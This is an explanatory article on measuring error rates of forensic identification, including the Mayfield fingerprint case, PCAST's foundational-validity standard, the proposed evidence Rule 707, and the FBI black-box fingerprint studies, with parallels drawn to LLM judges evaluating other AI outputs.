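# Validating human-plus-AI identification judgements: lessons from forensic error-rate studies

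## Identification decisions by people, by algorithms and by both

Forensic identification is the task of deciding whether two traces, such as two fingerprints, two fired bullets or two photographs of a face, come from the same source. The trained people who make these decisions are called examiners. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large test of how often fingerprint examiners are wrong, over a hundred years after they began this work. It was a black-box study, in which the researchers knew the correct answer for every item and recorded what the examiners decided, but not how they reached their decisions. In a 2016 report, the US President's science advisers urged other branches of forensic science to run the same kind of test. Algorithms now take part in many identification decisions, and AI models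 are used to make similar judgements about the output of other AI models, so the problem of measuring such errors also arises well outside crime laboratories.

### The Mayfield case

The fingerprint studies grew out of one mistake. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van near one of the stations, recovered a partial fingerprint from the bag and sent a digital image of it to the FBI through Interpol. The Office of the Inspector General at the US Department of Justice (DOJ OIG) later investigated how the FBI handled the print. The chapter *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* in its report gives the sequence of events.

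An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked features on the print and ran it against a database covering more than 47 million people. For each file he searched, the computer returned up to 20 candidates, each with a similarity score. Green found no match in a civilian file or a file of terrorism suspects. In the criminal file, he chose the candidate with the fourth-highest score, the left index finger of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager. Green did not yet know the name. He did not examine the rest of the list, which was normal practice in the laboratory. A retired examiner with 35 years' experience verified the identification on 19 March, and a unit chief agreed with it.

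In April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative, and the FBI Laboratory replied that it was absolutely confident in its identification. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court-appointed fingerprint expert also identified the print as Mayfield's. On 19 May the Spanish police named an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as its source. According to DOJ OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), Mayfield was released the next day, and the FBI withdrew the identification and apologised.

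The investigators could compare Mayfield's finger with that of the print's true source, Daoud, which is rarely possible in casework. In the chapter *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* they went through the 15 features that Green had charted as common to the print and to Mayfield's finger. Other FBI examiners later used ten of these features to identify Daoud, so the two fingers were unusually alike. The other five had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, and none of them was among the seven features Green had marked before the search. DOJ OIG concluded that he had reasoned backwards, finding in the blurred print what he had just seen in Mayfield's clear one.

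Reviewers disagreed about how much the computer was to blame. An international panel of fingerprint experts convened by the FBI thought the power of the database match had predisposed Green to see an identification. DOJ OIG disagreed because the computer had offered 20 candidates, Mayfield was only fourth, and Green had already rejected every candidate in several other searches. These are good reasons to doubt that Green deferred to the computer, but the computer still played a part, as DOJ OIG accepted. A search of a huge database brings up the true source, if that person is on file, and also the strangers whose prints look most like the one in question. Examiners call such a lookalike a close non-match, and they would seldom meet one if they only compared prints with those of suspects whom detectives had found by other means.

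One member of the panel, Ken Smith, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of false identifications. He told DOJ OIG that he had come across 25 to 30 of them, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. His recollection can't give an error rate, because nobody counted the correct identifications that came from searches over the same years, but it is what one would expect if searches turn up close non-matches.

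The search worked as intended, but it led an experienced examiner into an error that he would probably never have had the chance to make without it. Testing Green alone on ordinary pairs of prints could have missed this danger, and so could testing the algorithm alone. Validation should test the human-plus-AI system, meaning a person, an algorithm and the procedure that joins them, treated as one decision-maker. After the Mayfield error, an FBI review committee examined the scientific basis of fingerprint examination and recommended research on examiners' accuracy. The 2011 study was one result of that recommendation.

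### How a fingerprint search works

Fingerprint examiners compare latent prints with exemplars. A latent print is the mark a finger happens to leave on an object, and is often smudged or partial. An exemplar is a print taken from a known person under controlled conditions, with ink or a scanner. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe how a laboratory searches for exemplars that may match a latent print. An examiner first judges whether the latent print is good enough to search. A person, a program or both then encode it by marking the points where ridges end or split. A search algorithm compares this map of points with those on file and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. An examiner then usually compares the top 10 to 20 by eye.

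The algorithm's score and the examiner's verdict rest on partly different evidence. As DOJ OIG explains, the FBI's 2004 algorithm used the position and direction of the encoded points. It did not use the path a ridge follows between two points or finer details such as pores, both of which an examiner may use. The algorithm did not make identifications, and the FBI had no rule tying an identification to a score.

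Most examiners compare prints in a sequence known as ACE-V: analysis, comparison, evaluation, verification. The examiner first studies the latent print alone and notes what is visible in it, then compares it with the exemplar, and then chooses between identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) and inconclusive (neither). The FBI required no minimum number of matching features for an identification, and its examiners reported identifications only as absolute certainties. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) records that, since the Mayfield case, the laboratory has made examiners complete and write down their analysis before they see any exemplar. The rule is meant to stop them from reading features of the clear exemplar into the unclear latent print.

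The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that in some agencies a second examiner verifies a conclusion by reviewing it, while in others the second examiner examines the prints afresh without knowing what the first concluded. The examiner who verified the Mayfield identification already knew the first examiner's conclusion.

The algorithm can also fail by leaving the right person off the list, and then no examiner, however skilled, has a chance to put it right. The FBI's figures from the time of the Mayfield case look reassuring on this point: where a search led to an identification, the person identified had the top score more than 80% of the time. But that counts only the searches that ended in an identification. CSAFE (2025), a forensic research centre based at Iowa State University, reports on blind tests, in which test prints go through a laboratory as if they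 were ordinary work. The true source appeared among the top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time. Suppose that an examiner identifies 60% of the true sources that a search puts forward. Person and machine together would then find the source about a quarter of the time. (The real figure is probably somewhat better, since the prints that an algorithm can find are likely to be the clearer ones.)

### AI evaluators

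Developers of AI systems need to grade far more answers than people have time to read, so they often have another AI model do the grading. This model is called an AI evaluator, or a large language model (LLM) judge. In the simplest case, it receives a question and another system's answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the evaluator can pass a bad answer or fail a good one. Its verdict is therefore a classification, like a fingerprint examiner's, and can be described by the same rates, with good answers corresponding to prints from the same finger. The comparison is weakest on ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the judgement being tested. Researchers who collect the prints themselves know which finger made each one, whereas Lee and colleagues take human labels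 as the truth and assume that the labellers agree or have a rule for settling disputes. A labeller's mistake would therefore be counted as an error by the evaluator.

### Error rates and what goes into them

Two prints from the same finger are a mated pair, and two from different fingers are a nonmated pair. The table shows what might happen if examiners judged 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of them mated. The counts are illustrative, but they roughly match the percentages in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 156 examiners compared latent prints with exemplars returned by a search of the FBI's current database.

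| Verdict | 2,000 mated pairs | 8,000 nonmated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,200 | 16 |
| Exclusion | 80 | 5,600 |
| No conclusion | 720 | 2,384 |

The 16 identifications of nonmated pairs are false positives, the kind of error that put Mayfield in detention. The false positive rate is 16 out of all 8,000 nonmated pairs, or 0.2%. The 80 exclusions of mated pairs are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 80 out of all 2,000 mated pairs, or 4%. Sensitivity is the share of mated pairs that examiners identify, here 60%. Specificity is the share of nonmated pairs that they exclude, here 70%.

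Sensitivity and the false negative rate do not add up to 100%, and neither do specificity and the false positive rate, because examiners left some pairs undecided (third row of the table). Analysts can disagree about whether to include those pairs in the denominator. Excluding them gives a false positive rate of 0.28% and a false negative rate of 6.25% from the same verdicts, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows which pairs it includes.

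Each verdict depends on a decision threshold, the degree of similarity at which the decision-maker will say "same source". *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors*, by an expert group convened by NIST, treats the examiner as a measuring instrument and notes that thresholds differ between examiners and between laboratories. Some require a certain number of matching features, such as eight or twelve, and others have no fixed number. An examiner who lowers the threshold will identify more of the mated pairs but also more of the nonmated ones, so neither rate is useful without the other. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case of an AI evaluator that marks every answer correct. It has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and it gives a perfect score to any system it grades.

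### From an error rate to trust in one verdict

A court, or anyone else who has to act on an identification, wants to know how likely it is to be right. That probability is called the positive predictive value. In the table, 1,200 of the examiners' 1,216 identifications were correct, so the positive predictive value is 98.7%.

If the examiners perform the same but the base rate, the share of mated pairs among all the pairs they meet, falls from one in five to one in a hundred, then 100 of every 10,000 pairs are mated, and examiners identify 60 of them. They also wrongly identify 0.2% of the 9,900 nonmated pairs, or about 20. About one in four identifications is therefore wrong, up from about one in 75, although the false positive rate is still 0.2%.

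In general, with base rate b, sensitivity s and false positive rate f:

positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

An identification multiplies the odds that a pair is mated by a factor of s/f, which here is 60/0.2, or 300. Odds of 1 to 4 therefore become 75 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only about 3 to 1. Exclusions, by contrast, become more trustworthy as mated pairs get rarer. About 1.4% of the exclusions in the table are wrong, and at a base rate of one in a hundred fewer than 0.1% would be.

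A base rate of one in a hundred is plausible for database searches. If a list holds the prints of 20 different people, at most one of them is the source. If the source is on the list in only one search out of five, one candidate in a hundred is mated. DOJ OIG gives no such proportion, but it reports that the FBI's roughly 1,200 identifications from searches since 1999 came from a small fraction of the searches it had run. Ulery and colleagues point out that mated pairs are far more common when detectives already have a suspect for other reasons.

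Even an official source, the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), confuses the two quantities. It says the 2011 study's false positive rate of 0.1% means that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they declared a common source. The rate is actually the share of nonmated pairs that examiners wrongly declared to have a common source. About two in 1,000 identifications in that study were wrong, and the proportion would have been higher with a lower base rate of mated pairs.

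To judge the reliability of one verdict from a published error rate, one needs an estimate of the base rate in cases of that kind. One must also assume that the pair in question is about as hard as the pairs in the test, which would have been a poor assumption for the Mayfield print. DOJ OIG searched the literature for prints from different people that shared a run of matching features, and the closest examples it found had eight or nine, while Mayfield's and Daoud's prints shared as many as ten.

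## Foundational validity, and which method is being validated

A court can't judge how far to trust an identification without knowing how often the method behind it produces errors, and for many kinds of forensic evidence nobody had measured this. In 2015 Barack Obama, then US president, wanted to know what further scientific steps could help make forensic evidence sound. He put the question to a panel of scientists and engineers called the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). In response, PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) set out a standard called foundational validity.

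A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable (the same examiner gives the same answer again), reproducible (different examiners give the same answer) and accurate, at levels that have been measured and suit the intended use. PCAST applied this standard to methods that compare features of two samples, such as fingerprints, bullets, shoeprints, bitemarks, hairs or DNA.

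### PCAST's argument

PCAST began from the general scientific rule that a claim about the world counts as valid only once someone has tested it. An examiner who says he can tell whether two bullets came from the same gun is making such a claim. How to test it depends on the kind of method he uses.

PCAST calls a method objective if its instructions are so detailed that a machine, or a person using almost no judgement, could carry out every step. Researchers can then test each step separately. A method is subjective if important steps rest on human judgement, such as which features to use or how much similarity is enough. Researchers can't test these steps separately, because nobody has specified them. PCAST concluded that researchers must instead treat the method as a black box in the examiner's head and run black-box studies, in which many examiners make many independent comparisons. More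 than one research group should run these studies, under conditions like those in which examiners will use the method.

PCAST held that experience, certification, accreditation and agreement among practitioners can't replace such tests. In an addendum the following January, PCAST (2017) called experience and judgement critical to practising a valid method correctly. But experience and judgement can't be used to measure how often the method gives the wrong answer, and casework rarely can either, because examiners seldom learn for certain who left a print. The retired examiner who verified the mistaken Mayfield identification had 35 years' experience, and the error might never have been found without the Spanish police.

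A measured error rate also limits what an expert may claim. PCAST says that if a method has a false positive rate of 1 in 50, experts should not imply that it does better. At that rate, if only 1 in 100 compared pairs were mated, an identification would more likely be wrong than right, even if examiners identified every mated pair.

PCAST treats validity as applied, meaning whether an expert has used a valid method properly in a particular case, as a separate question. Tests must have shown that the examiner can apply the method reliably, and the laboratory must make its notes and procedures available so that others can check that the examiner did so. The expert should also report the method's false positive rate and sensitivity, and show that the samples in the validation studies are relevant to the case. That last requirement could be difficult to meet for a pair of fingerprints as hard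 as the one in the Mayfield case.

### Which methods passed

PCAST reached verdicts on seven methods, which the addendum confirmed after a further search of the literature.

| Method | Foundationally valid? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Yes | Studies had tested each step, and the steps need little judgement |
| Latent fingerprints | Yes | Black-box studies had measured examiners' errors |
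| DNA from complex mixtures | Within limits | Some computer programs had passed tests on a limited range of mixtures |
| Firearms | Not yet | Only one study had a suitable design |
| Bitemarks | No | No study supported the method, and observed false positive rates were typically above 10% |
| Footwear (linking a print to one particular shoe) | No | No study had tested whether examiners get the answer right |
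| Microscopic hair comparison | No | No study supported the method |

PCAST found design flaws in most of the many studies that firearms examiners could cite. The worst design was the closed set, in which the true source of every questioned bullet or cartridge case is always among the options. An examiner can do well by picking the closest match, and never has to recognise that none of the options fits. According to the PCAST addendum, closed-set studies underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than 100-fold.

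PCAST criticized hair comparison by citing a 2002 FBI study of real casework, in which DNA tests showed that 11% of the hairs examiners had found indistinguishable under the microscope came from different people. PCAST called this a stunningly high error rate, but it is the share of declared matches that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which is the share of pairs from different people that were declared matches. Suppose four out of five pairs in that casework came from the same person, and examiners matched all of those. They must then also have matched nearly half of the pairs from different people for 11% of their matches to be wrong.

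### Objections to the standard

The Justice Department announced that it would not follow PCAST's recommendations. On the day the report came out, it complained that PCAST had ignored numerous published studies that seemed to meet PCAST's own criteria. The FBI, which is part of the Department, also suggested that PCAST might have missed relevant research. PCAST then invited the Department and others to name any studies it had missed. It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. In late December 2016, the Department said that it had no further studies to offer. PCAST's account of the evidence therefore held up at that time.

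In a later statement, the Department of Justice objected to the standard itself. PCAST had described feature comparison as part of metrology, the science of measurement. The Department replied that examiners observe features without measuring them, and report conclusions such as "exclusion", which have no magnitude. This is a fair description of how fingerprint examiners work, but it barely weakens PCAST's argument. Researchers can count wrong answers whether or not the answers are numbers. PCAST wanted researchers to test the examiners because examiners don't apply a numerical rule that could be tested instead.

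The Department also denied that black-box studies are the only way to establish an error rate. PCAST accepts another route for objective methods, and the legal scholar Michael Saks has described more than one route to validation. The dispute is about subjective methods. Many forensic organisations told PCAST that they could validate these methods without testing examiners on known answers, but according to PCAST none said how. Some pointed to research on how much fingerprints or hairs differ between people. Such research can show that differences exist, but not how often examiners find them in a smudged print or a single hair.

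Fingerprint specialists on a subcommittee of the Organization of Scientific Area Committees, which works on forensic standards under NIST, agreed that black-box studies were needed. But they feared that these studies would use up scarce research money and leave too little for studying how examiners reach decisions, which might lead to more objective methods. PCAST largely agreed where black-box studies had already established a method's validity, as it thought they had for fingerprints. It added that a discipline without such studies could drop its subjective method and develop an objective one instead.

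The Department had a stronger case when it objected to a set of design criteria that a study must meet in full. Firearms comparison had one well-designed study and bitemark comparison had none, yet neither passed. Some researchers argued in 2025 that foundational validity is better seen as a continuum. PCAST's own definition is compatible with this view, since it requires levels of accuracy that suit the intended use. In its addendum, PCAST added that the acceptable error rate depends on context and that a method has been validated only within the bounds set by the test items. On a continuum, one good study would count as some evidence for tasks like those it tested, and a second would add to it. But a judge still has to admit or exclude the testimony, and a continuum doesn't settle how much validity is enough to admit it.

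Other objections were legal. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts, allows a witness to qualify as an expert through experience. The Department stressed that, under the official note to the rule's 2000 amendment, experience alone can be a sufficient basis for testimony. But the same note requires a witness who relies mainly on experience to explain why that experience is a sufficient basis for the opinion and how it was reliably applied to the facts. An examiner who doesn't know how often such opinions are wrong will struggle to meet that requirement.

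In an article for the Texas District and County Attorneys Association, Benjamin Kaminar objected that PCAST had invented its own concept, and that it set thresholds for admitting evidence while claiming to leave admissibility to the courts. He has a point. The 2016 report states that PCAST does not opine on judges' decisions about admissibility, but the addendum describes the report as addressing when testimony should be admissible. Foundational validity is PCAST's term, and a judge may lawfully admit evidence that falls short of it, though admitting the evidence doesn't make it more accurate.

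### One name, many methods

PCAST treated fingerprint comparison as one method, but the researchers who proposed the continuum noted that fingerprint comparison has no single specified method. ACE-V sets the order of an examiner's work but not how much agreement the examiner must find, and laboratories differ in their thresholds and in how they verify conclusions. A black-box study that recruits examiners from many laboratories measures average performance across these practices, so the error rate of any one laboratory's procedure could be higher or lower.

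The history of DNA evidence shows the value of specifying a method. When prosecutors began to use DNA in the late 1980s, many people thought it infallible, but laboratories had no validated and consistent rules for deciding whether two patterns matched. After a New York court ruled DNA evidence inadmissible in a 1989 case, scientists worked out reliable procedures, and analysis of DNA from a single person became the standard for judging forensic evidence.

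PCAST reached different verdicts on different methods of interpreting complex mixtures, in which several people's DNA overlaps. It rejected interpretation by an examiner's own judgement, because subjective choices can change the answer dramatically. It accepted some computer programs, but only for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA. It also wanted evidence that the software carried out the method correctly.

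When a person works with an algorithm, the laboratory has more choices to specify. The forensic scientists Henry Swofford and Christophe Champod distinguish six levels of algorithm use, from no influence to complete automation. Between these extremes, for example, an examiner might reach a conclusion first and then use the algorithm's score as a check, see the score before starting the comparison, or review only the cases that are difficult for the algorithm. In each arrangement, the laboratory also needs a rule for what happens when the examiner's and algorithm's results conflict.

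These choices can matter more than how accurate the examiner or the algorithm is. The next table combines invented figures for an algorithm with the examiner's error rates from the earlier worked example. A pair counts as identified if it meets the rule in the left-hand column.

| Rule for an identification | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The examiner says "same source" | 60% | 0.2% |
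| The algorithm says "same source" | 90% | 1% |
| Both say "same source" | 54% | 0.002% |
| At least one says "same source" | 96% | about 1.2% |

The calculations for the combined rules assume that neither the examiner nor the algorithm sees the other's answer and that their mistakes are unrelated. The probability that both would wrongly identify a nonmated pair is then 0.2% × 1%, or 0.002%. With the same examiner and algorithm, the choice of rule for combining their answers changes the false positive rate by a factor of about 600.

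The assumption of unrelated mistakes is doubtful, especially after a database search, where a lookalike that misleads the algorithm may well mislead the examiner too. In the worst case, the algorithm would be wrong on every pair that the examiner gets wrong, and requiring both to agree would leave the false positive rate at 0.2%, the same as for the examiner alone. If the examiner sees the algorithm's answer first, that answer may influence the verdict and so change the examiner's own rates. Nobody can calculate how well the combination performs from separate tests of the examiner and the algorithm without knowing how the two affect each other.

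Each of Swofford and Champod's levels is therefore a different method and needs its own evidence. A study of examiners working alone validates the level with no algorithm, and a test of the algorithm alone validates complete automation, but neither gives an error rate for the levels in between, where a human-plus-AI system operates. If examiners may use the algorithm's output however they choose, a study can at most report how its participants happened to use it. A laboratory that wants to rely on the study's result has to write down what its examiners will see, when they will see it and when they may overrule the algorithm, and then follow the procedure that the study tested.

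Under PCAST's definitions, a human-plus-AI system is subjective whenever the person decides how much weight to give the algorithm, even if the algorithm is precise, so the whole system must be tested as a black box. PCAST's reason for using black-box tests also applies to an AI evaluator that grades answers without human review. Such an evaluator looks objective because a machine carries out every step, but a large language model doesn't follow a list of steps that researchers could validate one at a time. The method consists of a particular model, the instructions it receives and the rule that turns its output into a grade. A developer who changes any of these has a new method and can't assume that the old error rates still hold.

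### How US evidence law divides the problem

Rule 702 requires that expert testimony be the product of reliable principles and methods, and that the expert have applied them reliably to the facts of the case. PCAST meant its two kinds of validity to correspond to these two requirements. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, holds that Rule 702 already covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion. The court would examine whether the expert's reliance on the AI was valid.

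The committee was more concerned about AI output that reaches a jury without an expert. It gave the example of a witness who presses a button and reports a facial recognition result without knowing how the system works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such a witness, and the existing procedure for certifying computer records establishes that a record is authentic, but not that its contents are reliable. The committee therefore drafted a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output offered without an expert if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony from a person.

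According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first draft of the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony could already deal with sophisticated computer analysis.

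A redraft that the committee discussed in May 2026 refers to "artificial intelligence" instead and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain to the court how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that indicate a low error rate. Where nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the draft note advises courts to exclude the evidence in most cases, though an expert could overcome this by showing how the system was trained and producing validation studies with a low error rate. This is close to PCAST's position on human judgement, in that measured accuracy can make up for steps that nobody can inspect. Under the note, courts should also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether it was validated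 in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand.

Committee members and their guests disagreed about whether the problem existed yet. Elizabeth Shapiro, speaking for the Justice Department, said that litigants were not yet presenting AI evidence without experts and that the Department would prefer no Rule 707. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished software that only copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that then looks for patterns or infers relationships in them, work an expert would normally do. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that a judge could now admit such an analytical conclusion through an ordinary witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702.

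The committee decided not to seek another round of public comment yet, and to discuss the redraft with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn, a discussion it set for 15 October 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Before the October discussion, LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged the committee to ask whether a party can meaningfully challenge AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. The project now looks less likely to produce a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it.

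Rule 707, even if the judiciary adopted it, would not apply to an examiner who testifies as an expert after using an algorithm. That testimony would still come under Rule 702, which requires reliable methods but doesn't specify whether the method is the algorithm, the examiner's comparison or the two together. A party could offer a study of examiners working alone, or a test of the algorithm alone, as proof that the combination is reliable, and the judge would have to notice that neither had tested the two together.

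## How a black-box study measures error: the fingerprint studies

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid based on two black-box studies. The larger was the 2011 study that the FBI Laboratory ran with its research contractor, Noblis, after the Mayfield error. The FBI and Noblis later repeated the study with lookalike prints from a much larger database and published the results in 2025.

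### The 2011 study

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, researchers used 356 latent prints from 165 fingers of 21 people. Fingerprint specialists picked these latents, and exemplars from the same fingers, out of a much larger pool. They wanted a wide range of quality, and included some very poor latents to see whether examiners would agree about rejecting them. The 520 mated pairs were random combinations of a latent and an exemplar from the same finger.

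Useful nonmated pairs were harder to make, because two fingerprints picked at random usually look so different that any examiner could tell them apart. The researchers therefore searched the FBI's database, which then held the prints of 58 million people, and built 224 nonmated pairs from the difficult comparisons the search returned.

The 169 participants were practising examiners with a median of ten years' experience, and 83% held a professional certificate. Each received a random selection of about 100 of the 744 pairs, on average 69 mated and 33 nonmated. They had several weeks to finish and were told to take as much care as in casework. They had to examine the pairs in a set order and could not return to an earlier one.

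For each pair, the examiner first saw the latent print alone and decided whether it was good enough to support an identification, good enough only for an exclusion, or of no value. If the examiner chose "no value", the software moved on to the next latent. Otherwise it showed the exemplar, and the examiner chose identification, exclusion or inconclusive and rated the difficulty of the comparison.

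The researchers based their main error rates on comparisons where the examiner had judged the latent good enough for an identification. Of the 4,083 such comparisons of nonmated pairs, six ended in a false identification, a false positive rate of 0.15% (the paper gives 0.1%). Of the 5,969 comparisons of mated pairs, 450 ended in a wrong exclusion, a false negative rate of 7.5%.

The researchers suggested some reasons why wrong exclusions were so much more common. An examiner usually needs less information to exclude a finger than to identify it, and examiners work in a culture that treats a false identification as the more serious mistake. They also get little feedback on exclusions. Although 85% of the participants wrongly excluded at least one mated pair, 65% had said they were unaware of having done so since their training.

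Some prints were much more likely than others to lead to errors. The six false identifications involved five latents, four of which came from galvanised metal that technicians had treated with superglue vapour and light grey powder. This treatment often turned the ridges light instead of dark. Only 18% of the latents in nonmated pairs came from metal treated this way. Distortion caused many of the wrong exclusions. In one mated pair with a badly distorted exemplar, 15 of 18 examiners excluded the true source and none identified it. Examiners did not always recognise when a comparison was difficult, and those who made the six false identifications rated only two of those six comparisons as difficult.

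### The 2025 study

By 2021, the FBI's database had grown to about 128 million people. The draft participant instructions for the new study, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, explain why examiners might now make more mistakes. A search covered some 1.28 billion fingers instead of 580 million, often with several impressions of each, and the search algorithm had become much better at finding similar prints. Strangers' prints near the top of a candidate list might therefore look much more like the true source's than they had ten years earlier.

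The study took its nonmated exemplars from searches of this database. It was open only to examiners who had done casework in the previous two years and worked at US government agencies with access to the database. Despite the "2022" in its name, the study was still collecting answers in 2023, and the call for participants, FBI Laboratory and Noblis' *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), set a deadline of 24 May that year.

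*Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes data from a study that assigned each of its 156 participants 80 nonmated and 20 mated pairs from a pool of 300. Participants were not told the proportion of mated pairs and could not skip or reorder comparisons. They gave 14,224 answers, 2,830 on mated pairs and 11,394 on nonmated pairs.

The new design also removed a weakness of the 2011 study, whose mated pairs included a greater share of poor prints than its nonmated pairs. This partly explains why examiners did worse on the mated pairs. In the new study, each of the 150 latents was meant to appear once with its mate and once with a nonmate, and a file-naming error prevented this for only one latent. Differences in latent quality could therefore have little effect on the comparison between mated and nonmated pairs.

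The next table compares the answers in the two studies. The 2011 columns come from the full counts reprinted in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (Hendricks and Neumann, 2019). The percentages are shares of all pairs shown to examiners, including those where the examiner found a print to be of no value, so the 2011 false negative rate is 5.3% here instead of 7.5%.

| Answer | Mated, 2011 | Mated, 2025 | Nonmated, 2011 | Nonmated, 2025 |
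|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 32.0% | 62.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 5.3% | 4.2% | 71.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 33.5% | 17.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| No value | 29.3% | 15.8% | 10.1% | 17.2% |

Examiners identified about twice the share of mated pairs in the later study. That share depends heavily on how many poor prints the researchers included, so the increase doesn't show that examiners had become more skilled.

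One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2025 study. The study's false positive rate rounds to 0.2% of 11,394 answers, which is 18 to 28 false identifications, so this person must have made at least ten. They judged roughly 80 nonmated pairs, so their own false positive rate was about one in eight or worse. Without them, the study's rate would have been less than half as high. No two examiners made the same false identification, but different examiners reproduced 15% of the wrong exclusions.

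The researchers found no evidence that false identifications had become more common, and suggested that the precautions some agencies take with search results may be working. The result is reassuring but only weakly supports that explanation. The two studies differed in their prints and examiners as well as in the database, and each recorded so few errors that a real increase would have been hard to detect.

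### Candidates from a search, without the search

The nonmated pairs in both studies came from candidates that a search algorithm returned, so the studies test examiners on the close non-matches that a search produces. But the researchers ran the searches, and each participant saw one latent and one exemplar at a time. The participants did not encode the latent for the search or work through a ranked list of candidates.

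This affects both error rates. The studies gave examiners a print from the true source in every mated pair, but the searches in CSAFE's blind tests left the true source out of the top ten results more than half the time. The two studies' false negative rates therefore don't count searches that leave out the source, which may be the most common way for a person and an algorithm together to miss it.

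The false positive rate is per pair, but an examiner who works through a candidate list compares many pairs per search. Suppose a list holds 20 candidates, none of them the source, and the examiner has a 0.2% chance of wrongly identifying each one. The chance of at least one false identification is then 1 − 0.998^20, or about 4%. The rate in real searches is probably lower, because candidates further down the list tend to be easier to exclude and a second examiner may catch the mistake, but it could still be much higher than 0.2%.

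The error rates are also specific to a particular database and algorithm. Upgrading either could raise the examiners' error rate even if their skill and methods stayed the same. The same is true of any human-plus-AI system in which the AI chooses what the person sees.

### The upper confidence bound

A study that finds no errors has not shown that the error rate is zero. With an upper confidence bound, one can work out how high the true rate might be without making the study's result surprising. Suppose that examiners make no errors in n independent trials. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

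(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a study finds no errors in 100 trials, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without an error. The shortcut is less accurate for very small studies. For ten error-free trials, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

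When a study finds errors, the bound is the error rate at which it would have had only a 5% chance of finding that many or fewer. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one error and about 11.8 for six.

PCAST used this method for fingerprints. It counted six false positives in 3,628 comparisons from the 2011 study, a rate of 0.17% (1 in 604) with an upper bound of 0.33% (1 in 306), often quoted as "1 in 600" and "1 in 300". The arithmetic is right, but PCAST misdescribed the denominator as all the nonmated comparisons where the latent was good enough for an identification. There were 4,083 of those, while the 3,628 include only the 3,622 correct exclusions and the six errors, not the inconclusive answers. With all 4,083 comparisons in the denominator, the observed rate would be about 1 in 680 and the upper bound about 1 in 345.

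PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper bound because it saw underestimating the false positive rate as the main danger. David Kaye, a legal scholar who writes about forensic statistics, objected to several parts of this, and thought jurors should hear both ends of the range of plausible rates. He calculated that range as about 1 in 1,667 to 1 in 278 for the 2011 study. Its upper end is higher than PCAST's bound because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% above it, while PCAST's one-sided bound leaves 5%. PCAST's choice therefore gives defendants slightly less protection than the conventional interval would.

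Kaye also pointed out that PCAST had calculated its bounds with an older method, although the statistical literature it cited recommended others. For a study with no errors in 25 trials, PCAST's method gives a bound of 1 in 9, while the recommended ones give 1 in 10 or 1 in 14. The choice hardly matters for the 2011 study, because every method gives a bound between 0.31% and 0.33%.

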